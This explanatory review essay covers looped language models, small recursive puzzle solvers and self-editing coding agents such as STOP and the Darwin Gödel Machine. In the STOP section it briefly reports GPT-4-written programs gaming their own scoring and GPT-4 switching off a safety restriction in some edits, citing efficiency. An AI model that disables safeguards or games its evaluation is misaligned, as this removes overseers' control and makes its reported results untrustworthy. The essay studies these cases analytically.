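Some claims for looped models rest on comparisons with plain models that have the same number of parameters, which ignores the computation used by the extra passes. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, point out that a model with 2.6 billion parameters and four loops should be compared with a plain model of about 10.4 billion. They claim that Loopie, a looped model released in July 2026, outperforms a plain model by this stricter standard.

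Loopie is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token, so the model can store far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Loopie stores 20 billion parameters and uses 2 billion per token, while the plain model it was compared with stores 30 billion and uses 3 billion.

The researchers started from the plain model, which has 48 layers, and did three things:

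1. They halved the number of stored layers to 24.
2. They ran each layer twice in a row before moving on to the next.
3. They used the memory this saved to process twice as much text at once on each processor. This made the hardware more efficient, and they spent the gain on a larger model with 27 layers and greater width.

After about 600 billion of 800 billion training tokens, Loopie overtook the plain model on the average of eight tests, and it stayed ahead.

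The two models were "compute-matched" only in that each training step took the same time. The researchers estimate that Loopie did about 1.42 times as much arithmetic in its layers. Developers pay for training time, so the result has practical value, but it doesn't show an advantage at matched compute as defined here. The advantage may also have less to do with looping than it seems. Loopie saved memory because the training software kept intermediate results once per stored layer, not once per pass. A plain network could probably save much of the same memory by keeping intermediate results only after every second layer. Gao and colleagues used the same policy for keeping results in both models, so their comparison doesn't test this.

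Repeated training text may also help explain why Loopie moved ahead. The corpus for Loopie's main training run had about 570 billion distinct tokens. If the comparison used the same corpus, Loopie took the lead just after the text began to repeat, and a model with fewer parameters may suffer less from repetition. But repetition can't fully explain the result, because Loopie also did better in four smaller comparisons, which used between 150 and 500 billion tokens.

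*Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison. It keeps the amount of arithmetic nearly constant by using fewer experts in each pass. The attention part of a layer takes 6 units of arithmetic, and each expert takes 3. The plain model used 26 of its 80 experts per layer, so each layer took 6 + 26 × 3 = 84 units. A model that made four passes with five experts at a time also took 4 × (6 + 5 × 3) = 84 units per layer. Both models had ten layers and 700 million stored parameters.

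| Passes | Experts per token in each layer | Relative cost | Perplexity | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 84 | 18.36 | 38.84% |
| 2 | 12 | 84 | 17.37 | 39.00% |
| 4 | 5 | 84 | 16.58 | 39.53% |
| 5 | 4 | 90 | 16.54 | 39.53% |

Perplexity fell by about 10%, which is substantial, but accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, which could be noise. Five passes did barely better than four and used 7% more compute.

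This result appears to contradict Schwethelm and colleagues' finding, but their looped models had to store fewer parameters to keep the amount of computation equal. A mixture-of-experts model can keep all its parameters and use fewer of them in each pass. It can also send a token to different experts on each pass, so a repeated layer need not repeat the same calculation.

The plain model may still have been a weak baseline, since running 26 experts at once in only ten layers is an unusual way to use compute. A plain network could have 40 layers with 20 experts each and use five at a time. It would do the same amount of arithmetic and store only slightly more parameters, and comparing it with the looped model would show whether the gain came from looping or just from greater depth. He and colleagues don't report this comparison. It is also unclear how much a plain network would gain from the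 other changes in their recipe.

That recipe was essential to the looped models. In a smaller model with about 350 million parameters, simply repeating the layers three times raised perplexity from 20.1 to 23.8, and six times raised it above 1,300. The researchers attribute this to activations growing out of control as every pass added to them, and to the router repeatedly choosing the same experts. They made each pass's additions smaller, fed the original text back in, gave every pass its own router and carried forward an average of earlier results. With these changes, perplexity fell to 14.9 after twelve passes.

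Their most impressive result was an increase in average accuracy from 42.4% to 47.7% with nine passes through a model with 1.7 billion parameters. This is less relevant to a comparison at equal computation, because the nine passes took about nine times as much computation in the layers.

Sukthanker and Cameron cite another mixture-of-experts design, SMELT, in which looping helped even when the looped and plain models were matched on arithmetic, stored parameters and memory for earlier tokens. SMELT kept these equal by using narrower layers and more experts, and it worked best with two passes. Together these results make a reasonable case that looping can be a good use of compute in mixture-of-experts models, but not that it gives them abilities plain ones lack.

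### Training on very little text

Fewer parameters can be an advantage when there is little text to learn from. In *Loop Before You Leap*, Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million words, far fewer than a commercial language model is trained on, and repeated the text until the total reached a billion words. They then tested the models' grammar with BLiMP, which consists of sentence pairs such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

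| Network | Parameters | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, run four times | 97 million | 76.16% |
| 12 layers, run once | 97 million | 75.21% |
| 24 layers, run once | about 180 million | 73.84% |
| 48 layers, run once | about 350 million | 70.80% |

The looped network beat the 48-layer plain network by 5.36 points with the same arithmetic per token. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance and trained each network three times, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. But the looped network won mainly because the extra layers had made the 48-layer network worse. A 12-layer plain network came within a point of the looped one with about a quarter of the arithmetic, and that difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.12).

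The deeper plain networks seem to have memorised their training text. Their training loss fell from 1.88 with 12 layers to 1.26 with 48, but their grammar scores fell too. On image captions that were not in the training data, the looped network's loss was 5.83 and the 48-layer network's was 7.24. Looping therefore acted as a form of regularisation, since it allowed more computation without more capacity to memorise. Other forms might also work, since Hotta and colleagues trained all their models without dropout and note that stronger regularisation might improve the deeper ones.

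### Adding a loop to a trained model

Sukthanker and Cameron added loops to existing models, which avoids the large amount of compute needed to train a looped model from scratch. The loops helped only the smallest model.

Looping changed the 4-billion model's scores by less than one point even on tests hard enough to show an improvement. Sukthanker and Cameron used competition mathematics problems on which the plain 4-billion model scored below 50% and the 9-billion model scored 12 to 13 points higher. They also tried a training method designed to make the 4-billion model use its second pass. When they applied it after the model had learned to reason, accuracy fell by nine points, and each further pass lowered it more.

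A loop may need much more training than the paper's experiments could provide. The successful conversions it cites used roughly 50 to 84 billion tokens, whereas most of its own models were trained on less than half a billion. Some were trained on up to 5.2 billion, but even then the looped 0.8-billion-parameter model never caught up with a plain model trained with the same compute.

They found the same pattern when they trained a model with 113 million parameters from scratch. The looped version had a lower loss (3.289) than the plain version (3.308). But the plain version reached 3.250 when they used the loop's extra compute to train it on more text instead. This agrees with Schwethelm and colleagues' results, although the two groups used different loops.

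Sukthanker and Cameron conclude that a loop is worth adding only when the model cannot have more parameters, for instance on a phone. After the same short training, the plain 4-billion-parameter model scored 83% on school and competition mathematics, while the looped 0.8-billion-parameter model scored 48%. The larger model took only 1.4 times as long per token but needed about five times the memory.

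### Reasoning and stored knowledge

Average scores could hide an advantage on particular kinds of task. A model stores facts, such as a composer's birthplace, in its weights, and running the same weights again doesn't add any facts. But some reasoning applies the same operation repeatedly. Suppose a text says that Anna's manager is Ben, Ben's is Carla, and Carla's is Dev. To find the person three levels above Anna, a network has to look up "manager" three times. A plain network that does one look-up at a time has to learn the operation separately in three places, while a looped network can learn it once and use it on every pass.

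Saunshi and colleagues (2025), whose work Schwethelm and colleagues extend, found that a small stack of layers run many times did nearly as well on artificial reasoning tasks as a plain network of the same total depth. Looped language models were worse at predicting text than plain ones using the same compute, but matched or beat them on reasoning tests.

Schwethelm and colleagues found only part of this pattern. They fitted φ separately to different kinds of question:

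- General text prediction: 0.46
- Questions that rely on stored facts: 0.58
- Questions whose answers are in a passage provided: 0.71

Looping therefore hurt performance less when the answer was in the text given to the model, as expected, although the intervals for the last two values overlap. On arithmetic word problems and simple reasoning, looped and plain models differed no more than separate training runs did. These models were small, and the researchers consider the effect on reasoning unresolved. It would be easier to detect in larger models trained on more text that contains reasoning.

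If looping helps with reasoning, it would be useful to let a model take more passes on harder problems, but so far this has worked poorly for general language models. Schwethelm and colleagues cite experiments in which the benefit of extra passes levelled off at about the average number used in training. Written reasoning is easier to extend for harder problems, whereas a loop with a fixed number of passes can't follow the cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps.

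### Small networks that solve puzzles

The most striking claims for loops come from puzzle solvers much smaller than any commercial language model. These solvers drew attention for their scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, is a harder version of ARC-AGI-1.

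The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang and colleagues at the company Sapient Intelligence published in June 2025, has only 27 million parameters. It consists of two small transformers, one fast and one slow, that keep updating their own lists of numbers:

1. The fast part updates its list several times, using the puzzle and the slow part's current list.
2. The slow part updates its list once, using the result. The fast part then starts again from there.
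3. After a few such cycles, the network produces an answer. It can then start another round from where it stopped, up to 16 rounds in all.

During training, the software compares the network's answer with the correct one after every round, so the network learns to improve a partly wrong answer. Wang and colleagues compared the network's two speeds to slow planning and fast detailed work in the brain. They reported a score of 40% on ARC-AGI-1.

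ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, measured HRM's accuracy at 32% on puzzles it had kept private. Its August 2025 ablation study, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, found that the two-speed hierarchy mattered little. Replacing it with an ordinary transformer of the same size, while keeping the outer rounds, lowered accuracy on the public puzzles from 39% to about 36%. Removing the outer rounds lowered it to about 19%.

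So the outer loop helped, but the loop the model is named after did not. The ablation doesn't show that the outer loop beats a plain network using the same amount of computation, because removing the outer rounds also greatly reduces computation. A plain network as deep as all the rounds together would be a fairer comparison, but with so few puzzles to learn from, it might memorise them, as Hotta and colleagues' deep networks seem to have memorised their text.

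ARC Prize also found that much of HRM's performance came from training on the test puzzles. HRM learns a separate code for each puzzle, so it has to train on the example pairs of every puzzle it will later solve. The final answers stay hidden, but this is still closer to practising each puzzle than to seeing it for the first time. When the researchers trained HRM only on the examples from the evaluation puzzles, it kept about three-quarters of its accuracy, so other puzzles had apparently taught it rather little that it could transfer.

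The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung described in *Less is More* (2025), takes the simplification further. It replaces HRM's two parts with a single two-layer network of about 7 million parameters. The network keeps a current answer and a list of working notes. It updates the notes six times, uses them to update the answer, and repeats the process. One version of TRM solved 87% of very hard sudokus, while HRM solved 55%. A four-layer version did worse than the two-layer one, another sign that extra parameters can hurt when there are few training examples.

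TRM scored about 6% on ARC-AGI-2 when ARC Prize tested it, and HRM scored 2%. TRM's score was remarkable for such a small network in 2025, when Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 5%. Frontier models then improved quickly, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 69% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 77%.

These scores don't show that loops are a poor idea, because the systems differ in nearly everything else. TRM is thousands of times smaller than a typical frontier model and was trained almost entirely on puzzles. Frontier models are trained on a large share of the public internet and write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They can also solve a new puzzle from the prompt without further training, whereas TRM has to train on the puzzle's example pairs first. TRM also cannot hold a conversation or write a program. The small solvers show that repetition can help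 a model with few parameters do well on a narrow task with little data, but nobody has shown that the same method produces a broadly capable system.

### What goes round the loop

None of these loops gives the network a representation of itself. In the language models, the loop carries a partly processed version of the text, and the designers usually feed the original text back in on every pass. When Schwethelm and colleagues left out this step in one model, training failed, with a loss of 7.40 instead of 2.79. In the puzzle solvers, the loop carries working notes about a grid and, in TRM, a draft of the answer.

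HRM and TRM learn to estimate whether their current answer is good enough, and they use that estimate to decide when to stop. This simple form of self-review is the closest thing to self-knowledge in these designs. Training could in principle lead a looped network to represent its own abilities, but the same is true of a plain one.

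## Do programs that rewrite themselves improve faster?

Among self-referential systems, an agent that edits its own code has the best chance of speeding up its own progress, because each edit also changes the code that makes the next one.

The agents in these experiments edit only their scaffolds. The language model's weights stay fixed, so an agent can improve only by using the same model better, for instance with better tools or more thorough checks.

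### An improver that edits itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built a simple version of this cycle in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. Their improver is a short program that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, scores them and returns the best. Because the improver is itself code, it can also take its own code as input.

For that it needs a score for improvers. STOP rates an improver I by the quality of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks:

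û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)),

where s is a starting solution to a task, u is the function that scores solutions, and L is the language model. In each round, the current improver receives its own code and this rating, and returns its successor:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden rule selects some positions and labels each string by whether those positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong, and a program has to predict the labels of new strings. Averaged over five runs, GPT-4's improvers scored higher after one to three rounds than at the start. Scores fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an openly available model. Some of GPT-3.5's edits, such as replacing random strings in a few lines, did little damage to a short solution but broke the longer improver. So the cycle helps only if the model can already write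 good code.

One of the better GPT-4 improvers also beat the original on five tasks it had never been used on. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. GPT-4 had rewritten the improver to use well-known search methods, such as keeping several of the best attempts and developing each further. These methods were in GPT-4's training text, so much of the knowledge behind the gain came from people, as it did with Eurisko.

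The experiment shows that a language model can improve the program that calls it, but not that self-editing caused the improvement. The evolved improvers also benefited from several extra rounds of search, and Zelikman and colleagues compared them with the original improver, not with a version in which the original improver made every edit.

STOP also produced programs that exploited their own scoring, as Eurisko had. One program returned its predictions in an unexpected shape, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. GPT-4 switched off a safety restriction in 0.42% of 10,000 separate edits, usually with a comment about efficiency. Later systems keep the scoring and the safeguards outside the code that the agent can edit.

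### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad edit can spoil all later ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, keeps an archive of earlier agents instead. It starts with a single coding agent and repeats this cycle:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. A high score and few offspring raise an agent's chances, but every agent has some chance.
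2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and proposes a change, such as a better tool for editing files.
3. The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and then on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

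The DGM relies on these test results instead of the original Gödel machine's proofs. Its archive lets it recover from bad changes. Two ancestors of its best agent scored lower than their parents.

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench tasks come from real problems in open-source Python projects. An agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and succeeds if its edited code passes a set of tests. Polyglot tasks cover several programming languages and mostly involve writing a solution in a single file.

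After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain was about a third smaller on the full benchmark, as one would expect if the best agent was partly lucky or had adapted to those 50 tasks.

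The remaining gains are real, but the starting agent made them easier to achieve. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept it simple. It could run shell commands, but its editing tool could only view or replace whole files. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, solved 19.0% of the tasks in this scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one, so the original scaffold was clearly holding the models back. Several of the DGM's changes removed its limits, for example by letting the agent view selected lines and replace short passages. The final agent scored about as well as the best independently checked open agent designed by people.

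Another of its changes was to make several attempts at each task and have a language model choose the best. That uses more computation per task, and an engineer could have added the same step to the starting agent.

To test whether self-editing mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version with a fixed improver, in which the starting agent made all the edits. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, and it finished below the full DGM on both benchmarks. This supports the idea that an evolving improver helps with coding. However, the starting agent had poor editing tools, which made it a weak baseline. A fixed improver with good tools from the start might have kept up.

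### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

The DGM's SWE-bench tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that people had checked. Zhang and colleagues chose it because they believed all its tasks were solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of them, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

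These flaws do little to undermine a rise from 20% to 50%. Bad tests lower the scores of both the starting agent and the evolved agent. Both agents also used the same model, so any training text it had memorized was available to both. The flaws matter much more when two agents both score above 80%, because a large share of the tasks they still fail may have faulty tests.

### Evolving and fixed improvers

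The DGM relies on coding skill being useful both for its tasks and for editing itself. An agent that gets better at judging scientific papers doesn't necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. Part of the DGM's improver also never changes, namely the human-written procedure that determines what to work on next.

*Hyperagents* makes this procedure editable as well and compares the result with a version whose improver stays fixed. The system that chooses parents and runs the tests still lies outside the agent's control in both versions. The main experiment has two kinds of task:

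- **Paper review:** The agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it.
- **Robot rewards:** The agent writes a formula that rewards a simulated four-legged robot for certain movements, and the robot then learns from those rewards. During the search, the goal is to walk forward. In the final test, it is to raise the body as high as possible.

The researchers ran each version five times, with 100 rounds to improve in each run. The table gives the median score on new tasks, with 95% intervals.

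| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Evolving improver | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Evolving improver, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

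This is the clearest published advantage for an evolving improver. *Hyperagents* reports that it is statistically significant on both tasks (p < 0.05). This slightly overstates the evidence, because an exact two-sided version of the test it used can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs of runs. But the intervals for the evolving and fixed improvers don't overlap on either task, so the difference is probably real.

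The gap on paper review is still misleading. The starting agent scored 0.0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Judging by one agent's notes, conferences had accepted about half the papers in its sample, so an agent that guessed in the right format would score about 0.5. Most of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 could therefore come from fixing the format, which a programmer could do in a few minutes. The versions with wide intervals fit this explanation, since some of their runs apparently fixed the format and others never did.

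A scoring rule further penalized failure by giving an agent zero on all the remaining tasks of both kinds if it failed a short initial test on either kind. The fixed improver did not get past this obstacle in 100 rounds. That is a weakness, but it is little evidence of how the two improvers would compare once their agents could give valid answers.

The robot task is a better comparison because the fixed improver made progress there and still finished well behind the evolving version. The evolving version's agents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, which raises its body higher than standing tall does. Even here, part of the early progress came from fixing reward formulas that didn't run.

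The version of the DGM with hand-written instructions scored 0.590 and 0.348, which is not significantly worse than the fully evolving version. A person who understood the tasks could therefore supply most of what the evolving improver had to discover. The evolving version is useful when nobody has time to write such instructions, just as a robot's model of its own body is most useful when no engineer is available. Making the whole improver editable brought no advantage on coding, where the DGM's original instructions already suited the task. The evolving version reached 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 30.7% for the original DGM.

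### Does a better improver work elsewhere?

If the evolving version had learned how to improve agents, its improver should also work on an unfamiliar task. *Hyperagents* tests this by giving an improver 50 rounds to produce better agents for a new task. The measure, imp@50, is the best new agent's score minus the starting agent's score. The improver stays fixed during these rounds, so imp@50 reflects how good it already is.

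The new task was grading solutions to math olympiad problems. The researchers compared the original improver with improvers that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards. They also transferred the two parts of each evolved agent separately.

| What came from the earlier runs | imp@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| The part that solves tasks | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| The improver | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
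| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

The improver accounts for nearly all the benefit, so the earlier runs produced a better improver, not only better reviewers of papers. The researchers attribute this to features that the agents had added to their own code, including a record of each version's scores and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one entry, an agent noted that its latest version had accepted 94% of papers and that the previous change had overcorrected. These notes are a useful kind of self-reference, similar to Metacat's record of its failures, because they describe the agent's own earlier versions.

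But the starting agent for mathematics also scored 0.0 because of its output format. The evolved improvers had already dealt with this problem in paper review, so the test may mainly have measured whether they could fix it again. A starting agent that already gave valid answers would make a much better test.

A longer experiment suggests that the advantage was largely a head start. When the improvers could keep changing for 200 rounds, agents that began with a transferred improver reached 0.640, and agents that began from scratch reached 0.610. The difference was not statistically significant.

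These results also help separate the effect of having a good improver from the effect of continually changing it. The transferred improvers stayed fixed and reached 0.630 in 50 rounds, about the same score that the systems that kept changing their improvers reached in 200. The original improver may therefore have done poorly because it was a bad one, rather than because fixed improvers soon stop finding improvements.

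The November 2026 revision of *Hyperagents* states that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Self-accelerating improvement would require the gains to keep growing from one round to the next.

### A test with a capable starting agent

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) tested an evolving improver on agents that already gave valid answers and solved at least 75% of the tasks in the key comparison. These agents edit themselves without seeing benchmark tasks or scores, and learn from records of earlier editing sessions, which include the model's reasoning, tool use and any errors.

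The search follows two lines of descent for ten generations. The instructions for one line are to look for missing abilities, and those for the other are to get better at changing approach when something goes wrong. Each agent can read the latest records from both lines and copy useful changes.

The records contain an example of one improvement leading to another. In the sixth generation of the search with GPT-5.6, one agent added a text-search tool and the other added a tool for reading the records. In the next generation, each copied the other's tool. Using the reading tool, the agents then found that several short excerpts could still add up to too much text, so they set an overall limit in the eighth generation. The final agents used text search in 8.6% of their test tasks but never used the tool for reading records, which could help only with further self-editing.

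Yang and colleagues ran a clean version of the fixed-improver control. The starting agent made every edit, but it worked on the latest version of the code and could read the same kind of records. In another ablation, the improver evolved without the records. The table shows the average success rates of the two final agents on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Version | GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
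|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Fixed improver | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| Evolving improver, no records | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| Evolving improver with records | 76.2% | 86.7% |

Keeping the improver fixed lowered the average score by 1.7 points with GPT-5.6 and 2.9 points with DeepSeek. Each average covers 240 attempts (two agents on 120 tasks), so these gaps amount to 4 and 7 successful attempts. The standard error for one agent with an 80% success rate on 120 tasks is about 3.7 points, which is larger than either gap. The error in the difference could be somewhat smaller, because all the agents attempted the same tasks. If two agents at this level attempted separate sets of tasks, each would need about 1,400 tasks before a 3-point gap could be clearly distinguished from noise.

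The tests add more uncertainty. If these 120 tasks resemble the whole benchmark, about 20 of them have tests that reject correct solutions. The best agents failed only 16 tasks, so a difference of a few tasks between the top agents may have little to do with programming ability.

Each result also comes from a single search, and Yang and colleagues say further work should examine how consistently the gains appear across independent searches. Their results so far are compatible with no benefit from an evolving improver, a small benefit, or even a fairly large one.

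The largest improvement came on a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. One GPT-5.6 agent raised its success rate there from 43.8% to 55.1%, while the other reached only 44.9%. Yang and colleagues didn't test the fixed improver on these tasks, so it's unclear whether the improver's evolution caused the gain.

### Choosing what to edit

A good coding agent may still be bad at producing better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the DGM, is meant to measure that ability. In their survey, Ren and colleagues call the measure "clade-level metaproductivity", where a clade is an agent together with all its descendants.

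Suppose agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks, but its descendants have solved only 20 of 60. Agent B has solved 10 of 20, and its descendants have solved 40 of 60. A has the better score of its own, but B's family has solved 50 of 80 tasks (62.5%) and A's only 32 of 80 (40%). The Huxley machine would therefore usually choose B for the next edit. It makes the choice by drawing a random number for each agent from the distribution

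Beta(κ(1 + s), κ(1 + f)),

where s and f are the family's successes and failures and κ controls how widely the draws vary. Families with few results have more variable draws, so they still get an occasional chance.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this method of choosing agents but gives the editor more evidence. In the DGM and the Huxley machine, each edit responds to a single failed attempt. The Mendel machine can also compare one agent's attempts at different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task.

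A simplified case shows the advantage of comparing failures. Suppose a failed task requires components 1, 2, 3 and 4 of an agent's code, and exactly one component is broken. An editor that picks one of the four at random has a 1 in 4 chance of finding the fault. If the same fault also causes a failure on a task that requires components 3, 4, 5 and 6, it must be in 3 or 4, and the chance rises to 1 in 2. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a model in which tasks depend on hidden components.

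The Mendel machine reportedly raised a Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. With the same scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9%. These are very large gains, but the method also shows that an agent's most useful evidence need not be about itself. When the editor compares two agents, it learns from the successes and failures of another line of descent. Better diagnosis would help an outside programmer in the same way.

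### Gains that don't transfer

Researchers rarely repeat runs of these systems because each run can take days. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran the DGM, the Huxley machine and their own system, ELITE, three times each with a DeepSeek model. All three systems started with the same agent.

In each generation of ELITE, the agent proposes seven changes to its code and makes each one in a separate copy. It then compares the seven programs and combines the changes that seem to work well together. It doesn't use task scores to choose its edits, and automatic checks confirm only that the new agent runs properly.

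The DGM and the Huxley machine used scores on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches. The researchers then tested the final agents on the same 60 tasks, and on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot tasks that the searches had not used.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
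| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The DGM gained about 27 points and the Huxley machine about 28 on the tasks that guided them, but both gained almost nothing on the others. This was consistent across runs. The DGM, for example, scored between 85.0% and 88.3% on the 60 tasks that guided it and between 62% and 64% on each of the other two sets. Its search had apparently found changes that suited those 60 tasks without making it much better at programming in general.

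The original DGM experiments had looked more encouraging. An agent that evolved on SWE-bench raised its Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, and one that evolved on Polyglot raised its SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%. This may be because the 2025 agents started from much lower scores, so basic repairs to the scaffold helped across benchmarks. But some general improvement was still possible in 2026, since ELITE achieved it from the same starting point.

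ELITE's advantage on the unfamiliar tasks is less certain than the DGM's lack of transfer. The scores are all consistent with about 50 tasks per set, which would leave a lot of sampling error even with three runs. ELITE's designers also ran the comparison themselves. They found the same pattern with a Qwen model, but ran the DGM and the Huxley machine only once with it.

One ablation supports the idea that selection by score causes the poor transfer. When ELITE picked the highest-scoring of its seven agents instead of combining their changes, its SWE-bench Pro score rose from 85.6% to 91.7%, but its scores on the other two sets fell from 73.3% to 70.0% and from 69.3% to 62.0%. This was a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

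Ren and colleagues also traced one full ELITE run. The first successful update raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more updates raised it only to 86.7%, and two of them made the agent temporarily worse. Percentage points become harder to gain near the top, but the share of failures removed also fell. The first update removed 54% of the agent's failures, and the next four together removed 27% of those that remained. Improvement therefore slowed over the run, at least over ten generations with a fixed language model.

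The comparison doesn't include a version with a fixed improver, so it can't show whether ELITE's later agents were better at editing than the first. It does show that claims about faster self-improvement must be tested on tasks the search has never used. Otherwise, an agent may seem to be getting better at improving itself when it is only fitting the same test more closely.

### AI systems that help to build their successors

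AI companies run a much larger loop when they use language models to develop new ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures, and the company found no sustained twofold acceleration. This loop can change the weights as well as the scaffold, so it could go further than the DGM or ELITE, but people choose the goals, check the work and decide which results to use. If progress sped up, it would be hard to tell how much the models had contributed, because Anthropic can add staff and computer chips while its models improve, and nobody can rerun the same year with an older Claude as the fixed improver.
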